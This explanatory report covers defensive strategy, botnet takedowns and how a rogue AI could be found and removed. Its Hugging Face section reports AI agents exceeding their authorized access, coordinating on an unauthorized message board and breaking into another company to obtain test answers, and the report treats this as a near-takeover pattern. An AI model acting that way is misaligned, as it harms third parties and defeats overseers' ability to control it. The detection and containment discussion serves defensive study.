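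As of late November 2026, the front has hardly moved this year. UA.News' *Ukraine Has Its Best Chance in Nearly Four Years* (2026) reports that the Institute for the Study of War counts at least 1,046 square kilometers liberated by Ukraine in 2026. Apostol's figure is a little over 800. By the institute's October count, Russia's net gain was only about 100 square kilometers. Peace talks continue, and the main dispute is Russia's demand that Ukraine withdraw from the part of the Donbas it still holds.

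The evidence so far favors a mainly defensive strategy with prepared surprise attacks where the Russian line is weak. It does not support another frontal offensive like the one in 2023. Even by the larger count, the ground Ukraine regained in 2026 is less than a tenth of what it regained in the fall of 2022, and the Russians will now be watching for the methods that worked around Lyman.

### Striking and parrying compared

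A simple calculation with invented numbers helps separate the considerations in these cases. Suppose a defender expects *N* more attacks, each with a chance *p* of breaking through. If he only parries, his chance of surviving them all is (1 − *p*)^*N*, as in the earlier arithmetic of repeated attacks.

Alternatively, he strikes first. The strike brings disaster with chance *c*, for example because he loses his army abroad. If it does not, it removes the enemy with chance *q*. If it does neither, he is back where he started and has to parry all *N* attacks. His chance of success is then

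(1 − *c*)[*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)^*N*].

If a defender faces 100 more attacks and a strike has an even chance of removing the enemy, whether he should strike depends heavily on how good his defense already is. If each attack has a 1% chance of breaking through, parrying succeeds only about 37% of the time, and striking is better if the risk of disaster is below about 46%. If each attack has a 0.1% chance, parrying succeeds about 90% of the time, and striking is better only if the risk of disaster is below about 5%.

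| Chance that the strike removes the enemy (*q*) | Highest acceptable risk of disaster if *p* = 1% | Highest acceptable risk of disaster if *p* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 1% |
| 50% | 46% | 5% |
| 90% | 61% | 9% |

In the right-hand column, even a strike that is almost sure to work is a bad idea if it carries a one in ten risk of disaster. A defender with strong walls should therefore be much more reluctant to strike than one with weak walls, although he may well have the better army.

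The model leaves out partial success. A strike that never removes the enemy but always halves the number of later attacks, from 100 to 50, would justify a risk of disaster of up to 40% with the weaker defense and 5% with the stronger one. A strike with an even chance of ending the attacks altogether would justify only slightly more risk. The depots and refineries that a defender can reach may therefore be worth hitting even if the enemy survives.

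It also leaves out escalation. A defender who is doing well has the most to lose by provoking an enemy he cannot remove. If a failed strike provokes the enemy into attacks that are twice as likely to succeed, the acceptable risk of disaster falls from 46% to 35% with the weaker defense, and from 5% to about 0.5% with the stronger.

Finally, both sides learn. An early strike is more attractive if the enemy improves with each attempt, and less attractive if the defender improves faster. The defender can also study his target before striking. Suppose that each attack has a 1% chance of breaking through, a strike has a 50% chance of removing the enemy, and the risk of disaster is 20%. If the defender strikes at once, he succeeds about 55% of the time. If he first spends the length of ten attacks on reconnaissance, and this cuts the risk of disaster to 10%, his chance of success rises to 57%.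 If the same reconnaissance takes as long as thirty attacks, his chance falls to 50%, and he would do better to strike at once.

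## What botnet takedowns show about eliminating hostile software

The calculation comparing striking with parrying used invented figures for the chance that a strike removes the enemy. Some real figures exist for hostile software. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under one operator's control. Police, companies and researchers have been trying to destroy botnets for more than fifteen years, and researchers have measured the results in several cases.

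Botnets are the closest measured example of hostile software spread across other people's machines. The program runs on thousands or millions of computers in many countries, and most of the owners do not know it is there, so nobody can switch all of it off at once. The infected computers can still be counted because they regularly contact a server for orders, and whoever takes over that server can see which ones connect.

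Defenders have three ways to fight a botnet:

- **Protect and clean single machines.** Software companies issue patches and removal tools, and internet providers warn customers whose computers are infected. This removes the program itself, but it depends on a great many owners doing something.
- **Seize or redirect the control servers.** This can cut off every infected computer on the same day. The program stays on the computers, and it may work again if the operator finds another way to reach it.
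- **Arrest the operators.** This removes the people who would rebuild the botnet, provided that police can identify them and that the country they live in will cooperate.

### Conficker

Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It appeared in November 2008 and spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched four weeks earlier, but many owners had not installed the patch.

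Every day, each computer infected with Conficker generated a list of 250 domain names and tried to reach them for instructions. The operator needed to register only one of these names, while defenders had to block all of them. Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, formed the Conficker Working Group to block them. According to the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a report commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, the operator responded by releasing a new version, which reached nearly a million of the infected computers despite the group's efforts. From April 1, 2009, this version generated 50,000 names a day, and the group had less than three weeks to arrange the blocking with more than 100 countries.

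If each name independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of slipping through, this change would cut the share of days on which defenders blocked every name from about 98%, with 250 names, to less than 1%, with 50,000.

The group's members considered keeping the operator from regaining control their biggest success, and failing to clean the infected computers their biggest failure. The report relies on interviews with 15 of them, so the praise is partly their own. It is also a little generous, because the operators could still reach some of the computers. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that in April 2009 they used these to sell a fake antivirus program for $50 to $100, and that close to a million people bought it. Police arrested several people over the scheme in 2011, but by then the attackers had largely abandoned the botnet.

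Asghari and colleagues studied what happened to the infected computers. The working group had directed the blocked names to sinkholes, servers that log every computer trying to make contact. The logs ran from February 2009 to September 2014. Many home computers change internet address, in Germany typically every day, so counting all the addresses in a week's logs would have inflated the totals. The researchers instead used the average number of different addresses per hour and compared the trends in 62 countries.

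Infections peaked around the end of 2010, then fell by 37% a year in the median country. At that rate, removing half of the infections takes about 18 months, and removing 99% takes almost ten years. Nearly a million computers were still infected after six years, even though the patch was released before the worm appeared and the attackers were no longer resisting. In many countries, infections declined more slowly than the use of the old Windows versions they depended on.

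Germany, Japan, Australia and a few other countries had national programs that warned owners through their internet providers and helped them remove the Conficker worm. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster there, but because there were so few of these countries, their test could easily have missed a modest benefit. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016), a study of the Dutch program, found that the Netherlands cleaned up Conficker somewhat faster than average.

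Some providers may have ignored Conficker because it no longer had an operator. Two North American providers told the researchers that they warned their customers, but that some customers ignored repeated notices and others were soon reinfected. Neglecting these computers was risky, because whatever had let Conficker in could let in other malware. About 15% of the addresses in the logs of GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in Conficker's logs. The overlap was 6% when the researchers matched addresses day by day.

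### Emotet

Emotet spread through email attachments and links, and its operators sold access to the infected computers to other criminals, including ransomware gangs. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over its servers. The Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports that about 1.6 million computers appeared to have been infected since April 2020.

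The police used Emotet's own update system to disable it. On servers they had seized, they replaced the malware with their own file. Infected computers downloaded this file at their next scheduled update. It cut them off from the operators but left in place any other malware that Emotet had already installed. On April 25, a timer in the file started an uninstall routine.

The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) says the mass uninstall effectively wiped out the entire botnet, but nobody could be sure of that. TechTarget's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* says German police reported more than 50,000 systems redirected to their servers. That number is hard to compare with the 1.6 million figure, which counts internet addresses over more than nine months. In Duo's *Law Enforcement Update Kills Emotet on Infected Devices*,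 Jérôme Segura of the security company Malwarebytes pointed out that the police knew how many computers had received the file, but not how many had run the uninstaller. His company also found that the uninstall routine stopped Emotet from starting but failed to move the program file, which suggests that inactive copies stayed on some disks.

Emotet came back on November 14, 2021, without relying on those copies. The operators of another botnet, TrickBot, installed a new version on computers they already controlled. Microsoft had claimed to have taken TrickBot down in October 2020, but it was active again by July 2021, according to SiliconANGLE (2021).

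The new Emotet grew slowly at first. Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* (2022) counted about 130,000 infected computers in 179 countries by early March 2022, most of them added since January. It was still smaller than before the takedown, and its operators had changed its encryption and parts of its structure. The operation had therefore kept Emotet off the internet for ten months and weakened it for some time afterward. But it had not removed the people who knew how to rebuild it, or their business partners. *Marked for Disruption* (2021), a review of earlier takedowns, identifies this as the basic problem. Operators who escape prosecution can start again, and they often make the next botnet harder to attack.

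### More recent operations

Police have had less success against websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops working. Customers pay a few dollars a month, and some of the sites use botnets to send the traffic. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to the 48 largest sites, about half of those operating at the time. Police seized 13 more domains in May 2023.

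*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff et al., 2025) measured the results using web traffic and millions of attack records. More than half of the sites seized in December came back, typically within a day, and every site seized in May came back, typically within two days. The new addresses drew 80% to 90% fewer visitors than the old ones. The December seizures reduced attacks worldwide by 20% to 40% for six weeks at most, and the May seizures had very little effect. Some of the researchers had helped the police monitor and rank the sites, so they had no obvious reason to understate the results.

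Search advertisements may have worked better for a while, at much lower cost. From December 2017 to June 2018, British police spent a few thousand pounds on advertisements warning would-be customers that these attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for those six months while they kept rising elsewhere. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended. In December 2024 police returned to seizures, taking 27 more sites and arresting three operators.

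In May 2025, Microsoft and several police forces seized or blocked about 2,300 domains used by Lumma Stealer, a program that steals passwords. Microsoft had found it on more than 394,000 Windows computers in the previous two months. Lumma's operators soon set up new servers, and by July they were again targeting their usual number of accounts, according to the security company Trend Micro.

In all these cases people rebuilt what they had lost, but the Mozi botnet survived without any such effort. It infected routers, video recorders and similar devices, and it had no central servers to seize, because every infected device stored the program and a list of other infected devices. In late 2023 either its creators or the Chinese authorities sent out a kill switch that replaced the program.

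Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen monitored what was left of the Mozi botnet for ten months in 2025 and reported in *MoZombie* an average of 12,501 infected devices a day, compared with about 17,000 in a 2022 study. The two studies used somewhat different methods, so the true decline may be larger or smaller. Either way, Mozi was still spreading through the same old security flaws two years after its supposed end, with no sign of its original maintainers.

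### Persistent engagement and its critics

Governments and their critics disagree about how much a defender can gain by pursuing attackers on other people's networks. Since 2018, US Cyber Command, which runs American military operations in cyberspace, has followed a policy of "persistent engagement." Its forces work continuously outside American networks to find and disrupt attackers before they strike.

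Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett defend this policy in what they call cyber persistence theory. They argue that adversaries on a shared network are always in contact with their targets and can always look for new weaknesses. Most of their attacks are too small to justify a war, so threats of retaliation do not stop them. A state that protects only its own networks therefore lets adversaries choose when and where to attack next, and it can regain the initiative only by acting continuously itself.

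This resembles Clausewitz's argument from repeated attack, but it reverses his view that waiting favors the defender. Unlike an invading army, a hacker hardly tires, and he can prepare out of the defender's sight. But a defender who knows his network better than any intruder does has an advantage similar to that of prepared ground, which the theory may undervalue.

Critics worry mainly that disruption will lead to escalation and that it will have only a temporary effect. Jason Healey of Columbia University warned in 2019 that adversaries might answer American operations with more and bolder attacks. So far, cyber operations have rarely led to military retaliation, though that restraint may not last. The botnet cases support the worry that disruption is temporary. The Washington Post reported that Cyber Command had disrupted TrickBot in the fall of 2020, around the time of Microsoft's operation.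 A year later, TrickBot was reinstalling Emotet.

Supporters can reply that Cyber Command wanted to protect the November 2020 election, and a few weeks of disruption were enough for that. This is a fair defense of the operation but a weaker one of an indefinite policy, because the state would have to keep repeating such operations against attackers who are learning from them.

The US government has nonetheless moved further toward the offensive. In its national cyber strategy of March 6, 2026, the White House promises to "detect, confront, and defeat cyber adversaries before they breach our networks" (quoted in Johnson, *New White House cyber strategy calls for aggressively confronting adversaries*). The Strategist's *Washington’s 2026 cyber strategy normalises offensive operations* interprets the strategy as making offensive operations a routine tool of policy. In RUSI's *Brief, Bold and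 Beautiful?*, Erica Lonergan emphasizes its continuity with the first Trump administration and with Biden's, which kept persistent engagement.

Cyber Command may not have enough people for all this. CFR's *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China, Iran* notes that it already struggles to staff its existing missions. IBTimes UK's *'Hack Back'* reports that a July 2025 law provided $1 billion over four years for offensive cyber operations and cut about $1.2 billion from civilian cyber defense. If those figures are right, the government is funding disruption partly at the expense of patching and cleaning, which is hard to justify from the botnet record.

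### Why private companies may not hack back

A company under attack might want to break into the attacker's server to delete the stolen files or shut the server down. This is called hacking back, and it is mostly unlawful. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into someone else's computer or deliberately damage it with code. The law exempts authorized police and intelligence work, but not victims defending themselves. Britain's Computer Misuse Act is similar, and an international convention of 2001 commits dozens of countries to outlawing unauthorized access. Permission from the United States would therefore not protect a company from German law if it broke into a server in Germany.

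There are also practical reasons for the ban. The computer from which an attack arrives often belongs to another victim. According to the Justice Department, the servers that distributed Emotet were typically ordinary websites whose owners did not know criminals had broken in. A company that destroyed such a server would mostly hurt the server's owner, and might also destroy evidence or alert the botnet's operators to a police investigation.

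Companies can lawfully block traffic, study malware, share what they learn with the police, and ask a court to hand over the domains that a botnet uses, as Microsoft has done many times. Police can get warrants to act directly on infected computers. In 2017 and again in 2019, members of Congress proposed a legal exception for some kinds of hacking back, but it never became law.

The 2026 strategy has reopened the question by promising companies incentives to "identify and disrupt adversary networks." Zero Day Diary's *Is “Hackback” Official US Cybersecurity Strategy?* (2026) says this sounds like a call for hacking back. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Yet Another Blog About Cyber Operations* says the strategy does little to clarify what companies may do. An executive order issued with the strategy tells federal agencies to draw on the companies' intelligence and capabilities, which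 would leave the government in charge. Neither the strategy nor the order can change the statute, so a company that hacks back on its own still risks prosecution.

### How long takedowns last

| Operation | What defenders eliminated | What survived | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker, from 2009 | Most of the operators' control | Nearly a million infected computers after six years | The operators never recovered the botnet |
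| Emotet, 2021 | Control servers and many running copies | The operators and their partners | Ten months offline, then a smaller botnet |
| Denial-of-service sites, 2022 | 49 domains | Most of the market | Six weeks at most |
| Mozi, 2023 | The program on devices where the kill switch worked | About 12,500 infected devices a day in 2025 | Unclear, but the botnet still spreads |
| Lumma Stealer, 2025 | About 2,300 domains | The operators | About two months |

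None of these operations removed every copy. The Conficker operation came closest to a permanent result, but it required years of daily blocking against operators who eventually gave up. The table contains only five cases, and researchers are probably more likely to follow up on a famous botnet that returned than on a small one that disappeared. Complete successes may therefore be more common than the table suggests.

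The value of a takedown, like that of the raid on the besieger's depot, depends on how long the enemy needs to replace what he lost. Ten months without Emotet were valuable, because a single Emotet infection in 2017 had shut down a North Carolina school district's network for about two weeks and cost it more than $1.4 million. A six-week disruption is much less useful. Police would need about nine equally successful operations a year to maintain it, and the second round of seizures in 2023 achieved far less than the first.

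The record therefore supports using takedowns to suppress a threat and gain time. They are most useful when defenders use that time to patch computers and arrest the operators, since otherwise the same people can attack the same weaknesses again. Unlike these botnets, a rogue AI might be able to plan its own recovery, so the botnet record is probably a better guide to how hard it is to remove every copy than to how long a takedown would last.

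## How a rogue AI could be located and eliminated

Police could count the computers in a botnet because the infected machines kept contacting a server for orders. A rogue AI might not depend on any such server, so defenders would have to find it by other means. To eliminate it, they would have to stop every running copy and remove every stored copy from which the AI or a person could start it again. This takes six steps:

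1. Notice the unusual activity.
2. Establish that an AI is behind it and that nobody is directing the AI.
3. Find the machines on which it runs.
4. Cut off its access to networks, accounts and computing power.
5. Stop the running copies and delete the stored ones.
6. Check that none is left.

### Where the steps can fail

Developers have been slow to notice or report what their systems were doing. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga lists three delays from 2026. A fabricated tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. The last two figures may include time spent investigating or deciding whom to tell. Mitiga has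 a commercial reason to stress the problem, though the 72-day figure comes from Anthropic.

Attribution is difficult because a criminal, a government hacker and an AI can all use the same tools, and a person may be giving the AI its orders. Police can try to arrest that person if there is one, but otherwise they have to find and eliminate the software itself.

As with botnets, tracing an attack may lead only to another victim's computer. Defenders would have fewer places to search for the largest AI models than for Conficker, which ran on any Windows computer with the right flaw, because these models need several specialized chips and a lot of electricity. But smaller models run on ordinary machines, and an AI could rent computing power under someone else's name. A stored copy is even harder to find because it is only a large file that uses no power and sends no traffic.

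Cutting off one copy may warn the others, so defenders may want to wait until they have found more of them. But the AI may keep spreading while they wait. Suppose there are 1,000 copies. Each day, every copy makes one new copy, and defenders then remove 60% of the total. The number falls by a fifth each day and takes a month to get below one. If defenders first block all copying, removing 60% a day gets it below one in eight days. If they cannot block copying and remove less than half each day, the number keeps growing.

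Removing a rogue AI depends on whoever controls each machine. They have to delete it from backups too, and may also have to remove other things it left behind. In one of this year's incidents, according to TechRadar's contributor, a security vendor and 14 other systems installed a malicious software package. Stopping the AI would not have removed the package, which was not a copy of the AI.

### Inside and outside one's own systems

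Driving an AI out of a company's network is like a tactical counterattack. The company recovers what it was defending, but the AI can try again from wherever it runs. A counterstroke has to reach the machines that keep the AI running, which usually belong to someone else. The laws against hacking back also bar the company from breaking into those machines, so it needs help from their owner, police with a warrant, or a foreign government willing to act.

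The exception is an AI that runs only on its developer's servers. The developer can then deliver the counterstroke without leaving its own systems.

| Step | AI only on its developer's servers | AI that has copied itself elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The developer's own logs and monitors | Logs held by many separate victims |
| Attribute | Match the attack to the developer's records of what it was running | Infer the source from behavior and captured files |
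| Find | Search a known list of machines | Search unknown machines, perhaps in several countries |
| Cut off | End the program or cut the power | Persuade or compel cloud companies and network operators |
| Remove | Delete files the developer controls | Rely on each owner, or on police with legal authority |
| Check | Inspect every machine on the list | No complete list exists |

The middle column assumes that the developer still controls its servers and can trust its logs. An AI that has taken over part of the developer's network might be able to alter both, and the developer would then be searching a network it could only partly monitor.

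### The attack on Hugging Face

The best real case so far is from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the agents were working under reduced safeguards and that an internal research model was mainly responsible. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research at OpenAI's request and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

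The agents seem to have been trying to do well on their test. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Fortune describes the agents as looking for answers to the test, while METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked. Nobody has reported that the agents planned to escape permanently.

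The attack lasted from July 11 to July 13, and Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them that day, nine days after the attack began and four days after the disclosure.

Hugging Face's defense achieved part of its negative aim. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk by OpenAI, reports that OpenAI's investigators asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials the agents had used and learned that they were already revoked. OpenAI realized only then that its agents had carried out the attack. Hugging Face had therefore closed that route without knowing where the agents ran. But it had not kept them from what they were looking for. OpenAI said they reached test solutions in a production database (Nairametrics,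 *AI Kill Switch*, 2026).

Only OpenAI could stop the agents themselves, because they ran on its computers. We can't tell from the dates whether the attack ended on July 13 because Hugging Face had shut the agents out or because the agents had finished.

OpenAI could have acted much earlier. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behavior behind the attack had emerged in the company's research environment in May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs of it. In its technical report, OpenAI maintains that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. This is plausible, but the company is judging its own safeguards after the event. It also makes the failure look worse, because the company had tools to detect such behavior and wasn't using them on its most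 dangerous tests.

The case is therefore mostly evidence about noticing and attribution. Once OpenAI knew, it did not have to hunt for the agents on strangers' machines, although some cleanup outside its own systems was necessary. Axios reports that the agents also accessed other companies' environments, and Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* mentions limited use of four accounts on outside services.

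Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but speaks for himself, is more pessimistic. He thinks the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, according to the introduction to his lectures in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). It mainly lacked agents that saw people as obstacles and wanted full control. That is a large difference, but agents with those aims would have had reason to copy themselves before anyone noticed, and nine days would have given them a long time to do it. At an invented rate of one doubling a day, a single copy would have become 512.

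### The federal response guide

On October 16, 2026, three American agencies published advice for developers titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence service; and CISA, which helps defend civilian government networks and vital infrastructure. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order directed federal agencies to use that term for artificial intelligence.

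The guide covers what the agencies call a control incident, in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. The agencies exclude actions that an outsider caused by tampering with the model or feeding it malicious text. An incident can happen entirely inside the developer's network. It need not involve hacking, so an unauthorized payment would count.

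The ten practices are voluntary and fall into five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get staff and organization ready |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; test and protect the monitors |
| Respond | Collect evidence; shut down the activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting |
| Report | Coordinate with those affected; notify the government; inform the public |

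Much of the advice on preparation would make a later search easier. The agencies want developers to limit each agent to the access it needs, route its network traffic through a monitored gateway, and build ways to stop it quickly. They single out channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights (the large files of numbers that make up a trained model) or run a model unobserved. They also advise developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit security flaws.

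The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarizes the later stages. Developers should have shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. Before restarting any agents, they should confirm that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work. They should also preserve the model's weights as far as an investigation requires.

Preserving the weights conflicts with elimination in the strict sense, because the developer keeps a copy of the system that misbehaved. Investigators can use the copy to learn why the AI acted as it did and how to recognize it elsewhere. The agencies are thus recommending containment rather than strict elimination, which is sensible as long as the copy stays secure.

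The guide is weaker on what happens outside the developer's organization. TechRadar's contributor points out that none of this year's victims was training or testing an AI agent when one attacked it, so none belonged to the guide's main audience. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in an earlier NIST workshop warned that agents may fail faster than people can respond. NIST now also plans to revise its general guidance on security incidents. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, December 3, 2026) reports new defensive guidance from CISA for government agencies and critical infrastructure.

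### The kill-switch bills

Members of Congress want to make some of this compulsory. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. Its main requirement, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), is that developers of the most powerful systems be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to do so in certain emergencies. Companies would also have to report incidents to the government.

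The bill would apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual technology revenue and to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, according to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal, citing Politico.

Republican Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a kill switch, but would let the companies decide whether to use it. On September 16 he asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Rand Paul objected. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) quotes Paul's concern that doctors might have to build kill switches into software that analyzes prescriptions. Paul proposed a bipartisan study committee instead, but Kennedy refused, saying it would cause further delay.

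The objection blocked the shortcut but did not defeat the bill. Even so, the prospects for passage were poor. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of the Senate's AI bills. The House bill was still pending in mid-September, when WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) noted that the House was about to leave until after the midterm elections. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

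A kill switch would help most with the fourth step and part of the fifth, on servers the developer controls. It would have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face only after someone had recognized them, and by then OpenAI could contain them without a new law. It cannot stop a copy running on someone else's machine unless that copy still depends on the developer. A third proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, more directly addresses finding an AI, because NIST would develop ways to discover and control agents. Its sponsors announced it on September 9 but had not formally introduced it a week later.

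### Whether an AI could copy itself elsewhere

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has studied the separate skills an AI would need to spread on its own. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that models had become much better at these tasks within about two years. The institute cautioned that the tests were simplified and controlled, and that models would probably still fail under real conditions.

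Those results are a year old and models have improved since, so the caveat may be weaker now. They also measure only copying. To survive, a copy has to keep paying for or stealing computing power while the owners of the machines try to remove it. No AI is publicly known to have survived this way for long.

### RAND's crisis exercise

RAND, an American research organization, ran a rogue AI scenario called Robot Insurgency four times with officials and analysts over two months beginning in spring 2025 (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). In each two-hour session, the participants played the president's senior security advisers.

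In the first turn, a cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who did it. In the second turn, a week later, the participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories.

Fifty people took part, if nobody attended twice. Seventeen were current or former government officials, seven of them senior enough to have headed or helped head a department. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and in one session all but one participant was an analyst. The participants' views are useful for finding gaps in planning, but they aren't a reliable guide to how real governments would act.

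The participants disagreed most about what to do before they knew who was attacking. They would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war and prepared for further Chinese moves, perhaps around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading. It would be hard for a government to mobilize against China while asking for its cooperation.

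A wrong guess could therefore do more damage than a slow one. The participants looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as hardening vital infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised. In Clausewitz's terms, these are ways of parrying, which a defender can begin before identifying the attacker.

Even after attribution, many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so widely. They wanted a plan for identifying, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and said the United States had none. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, or whether the government could shut down only some of them. They also wanted a way to study the AI quickly, but much of the expertise is in private companies.

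The scenario made the participants' task easier in one respect, because the organizers told them after a week that AI agents were to blame. In July, OpenAI took about a week to identify AI agents as the cause, even with its own records to consult. Investigators who had no developer to ask could take far longer.

### Acting without finding it first

If an AI had spread widely and defenders could not find all its copies, they might try to harm it everywhere at once. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, November 2025) examines three ways of doing so. It assumes an AI that threatens the survival of the government or of humanity, and considers only measures with worldwide reach that the United States might take alone and at short notice. This excludes cutting the power to particular data centers, which Vermeer considers better than a nuclear electromagnetic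 pulse wherever defenders know their target.

#### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that induces high voltages in wires and circuits below. At its strongest, about 50,000 volts per meter, the pulse would induce 500 volts across an antenna one centimeter long, enough to ruin small electronic parts. The aim would be to destroy the hardware and power supply the AI depends on.

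The pulse is strongest over a limited area. Vermeer estimated that one explosion would produce more than three-quarters of the peak strength over roughly 100,000 square kilometers, so covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, and at the same rate all of it would take 1,500. The explosions would also have to be spaced out in time, because each one disturbs the atmosphere that produces the pulse.

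Nobody knows how much equipment would fail. A metal-sided building without windows cuts the pulse inside to a tenth of its strength outside, and large data centers may be among the better-protected buildings. The power grid is probably more vulnerable, but its failure would hurt everybody as well as the AI. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. Vermeer concluded that the method may not be viable. His most persuasive reason is that people would lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight whatever remained of the AI.

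#### Shutting down the internet

A global shutdown would keep the AI from spreading further and its copies from coordinating. Vermeer looked at three ways to bring one about.

The internet consists of about 200,000 networks that announce to one another which addresses they can reach. If all the largest backbone companies withdrew their announcements at the same time, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of these companies are outside the United States, and other networks might automatically reject such an abrupt change.

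Defenders could instead disable the system that turns domain names into numerical addresses. This looks more practical because twelve organizations run its 13 root servers, and nine of those organizations are based in the United States. But other servers keep temporary copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.

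The third way is to disconnect the equipment. Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points, and more than 600 undersea cables are active or planned. Vermeer thought that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and certain groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. Complete disconnection is physically impossible in any useful time because satellites and private links would remain.

An internet shutdown would damage finance, public safety, industry and much else that people rely on. Vermeer found that all three ways would at best contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from each machine and organize this without the internet.

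#### AI tools against the AI

The third option is to release other software to fight the rogue AI. Vermeer described two kinds. What he called digital vermin would copy itself onto the machines the rogue AI was using and consume their computing power. Hunter/killer AI would search for the rogue AI and delete it. Unlike an internet shutdown, hunter/killer AI is meant to remove the rogue AI as well as contain it.

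Both tools would need to break into computers and withstand a capable opponent. The vermin could carry an off switch, but the rogue AI might find and use it. The hunter poses a harder problem because it may need as much independence as the AI it is chasing, so its makers could lose control of it too. But its makers could give it whole data centers, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from scattered machines.

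Vermeer judged these tools more likely to work than the other two options and much less destructive, but highly speculative. Neither exists in the form he described. They would also run on other people's computers in many countries, which would raise all the legal problems of hacking back on a far larger scale.

His paper is a preliminary study and reports no experiments. It lists what would have to be true for each option to succeed, and several of his doubts depend on how clever the AI is. An AI that could not find its way around a crippled network would be easier to contain than he feared. His argument for planning ahead holds either way. Governments that had already agreed on what to do could act locally and together, and there would be less need for one country to take desperate measures alone.

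### Checking that no copy is left

If a rogue AI has many copies, even a very thorough search will probably miss one. If defenders have a 99% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, their chance of finding all of them is 90% when there are ten copies, 37% when there are 100 and almost zero when there are 1,000. To have a 90% chance of finding all 1,000, their chance of missing any given copy would have to be no more than about 1 in 9,500. The same arithmetic applies to a defender who must survive repeated attacks, since in both cases the defender has to succeed every time.

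A search that finds nothing is still some evidence that no copy of the AI remains. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a copy remains, and that a search would find it 90% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that a copy remains falls to about 9%. If a second, independent search of the same quality also finds nothing, it falls to about 1%.

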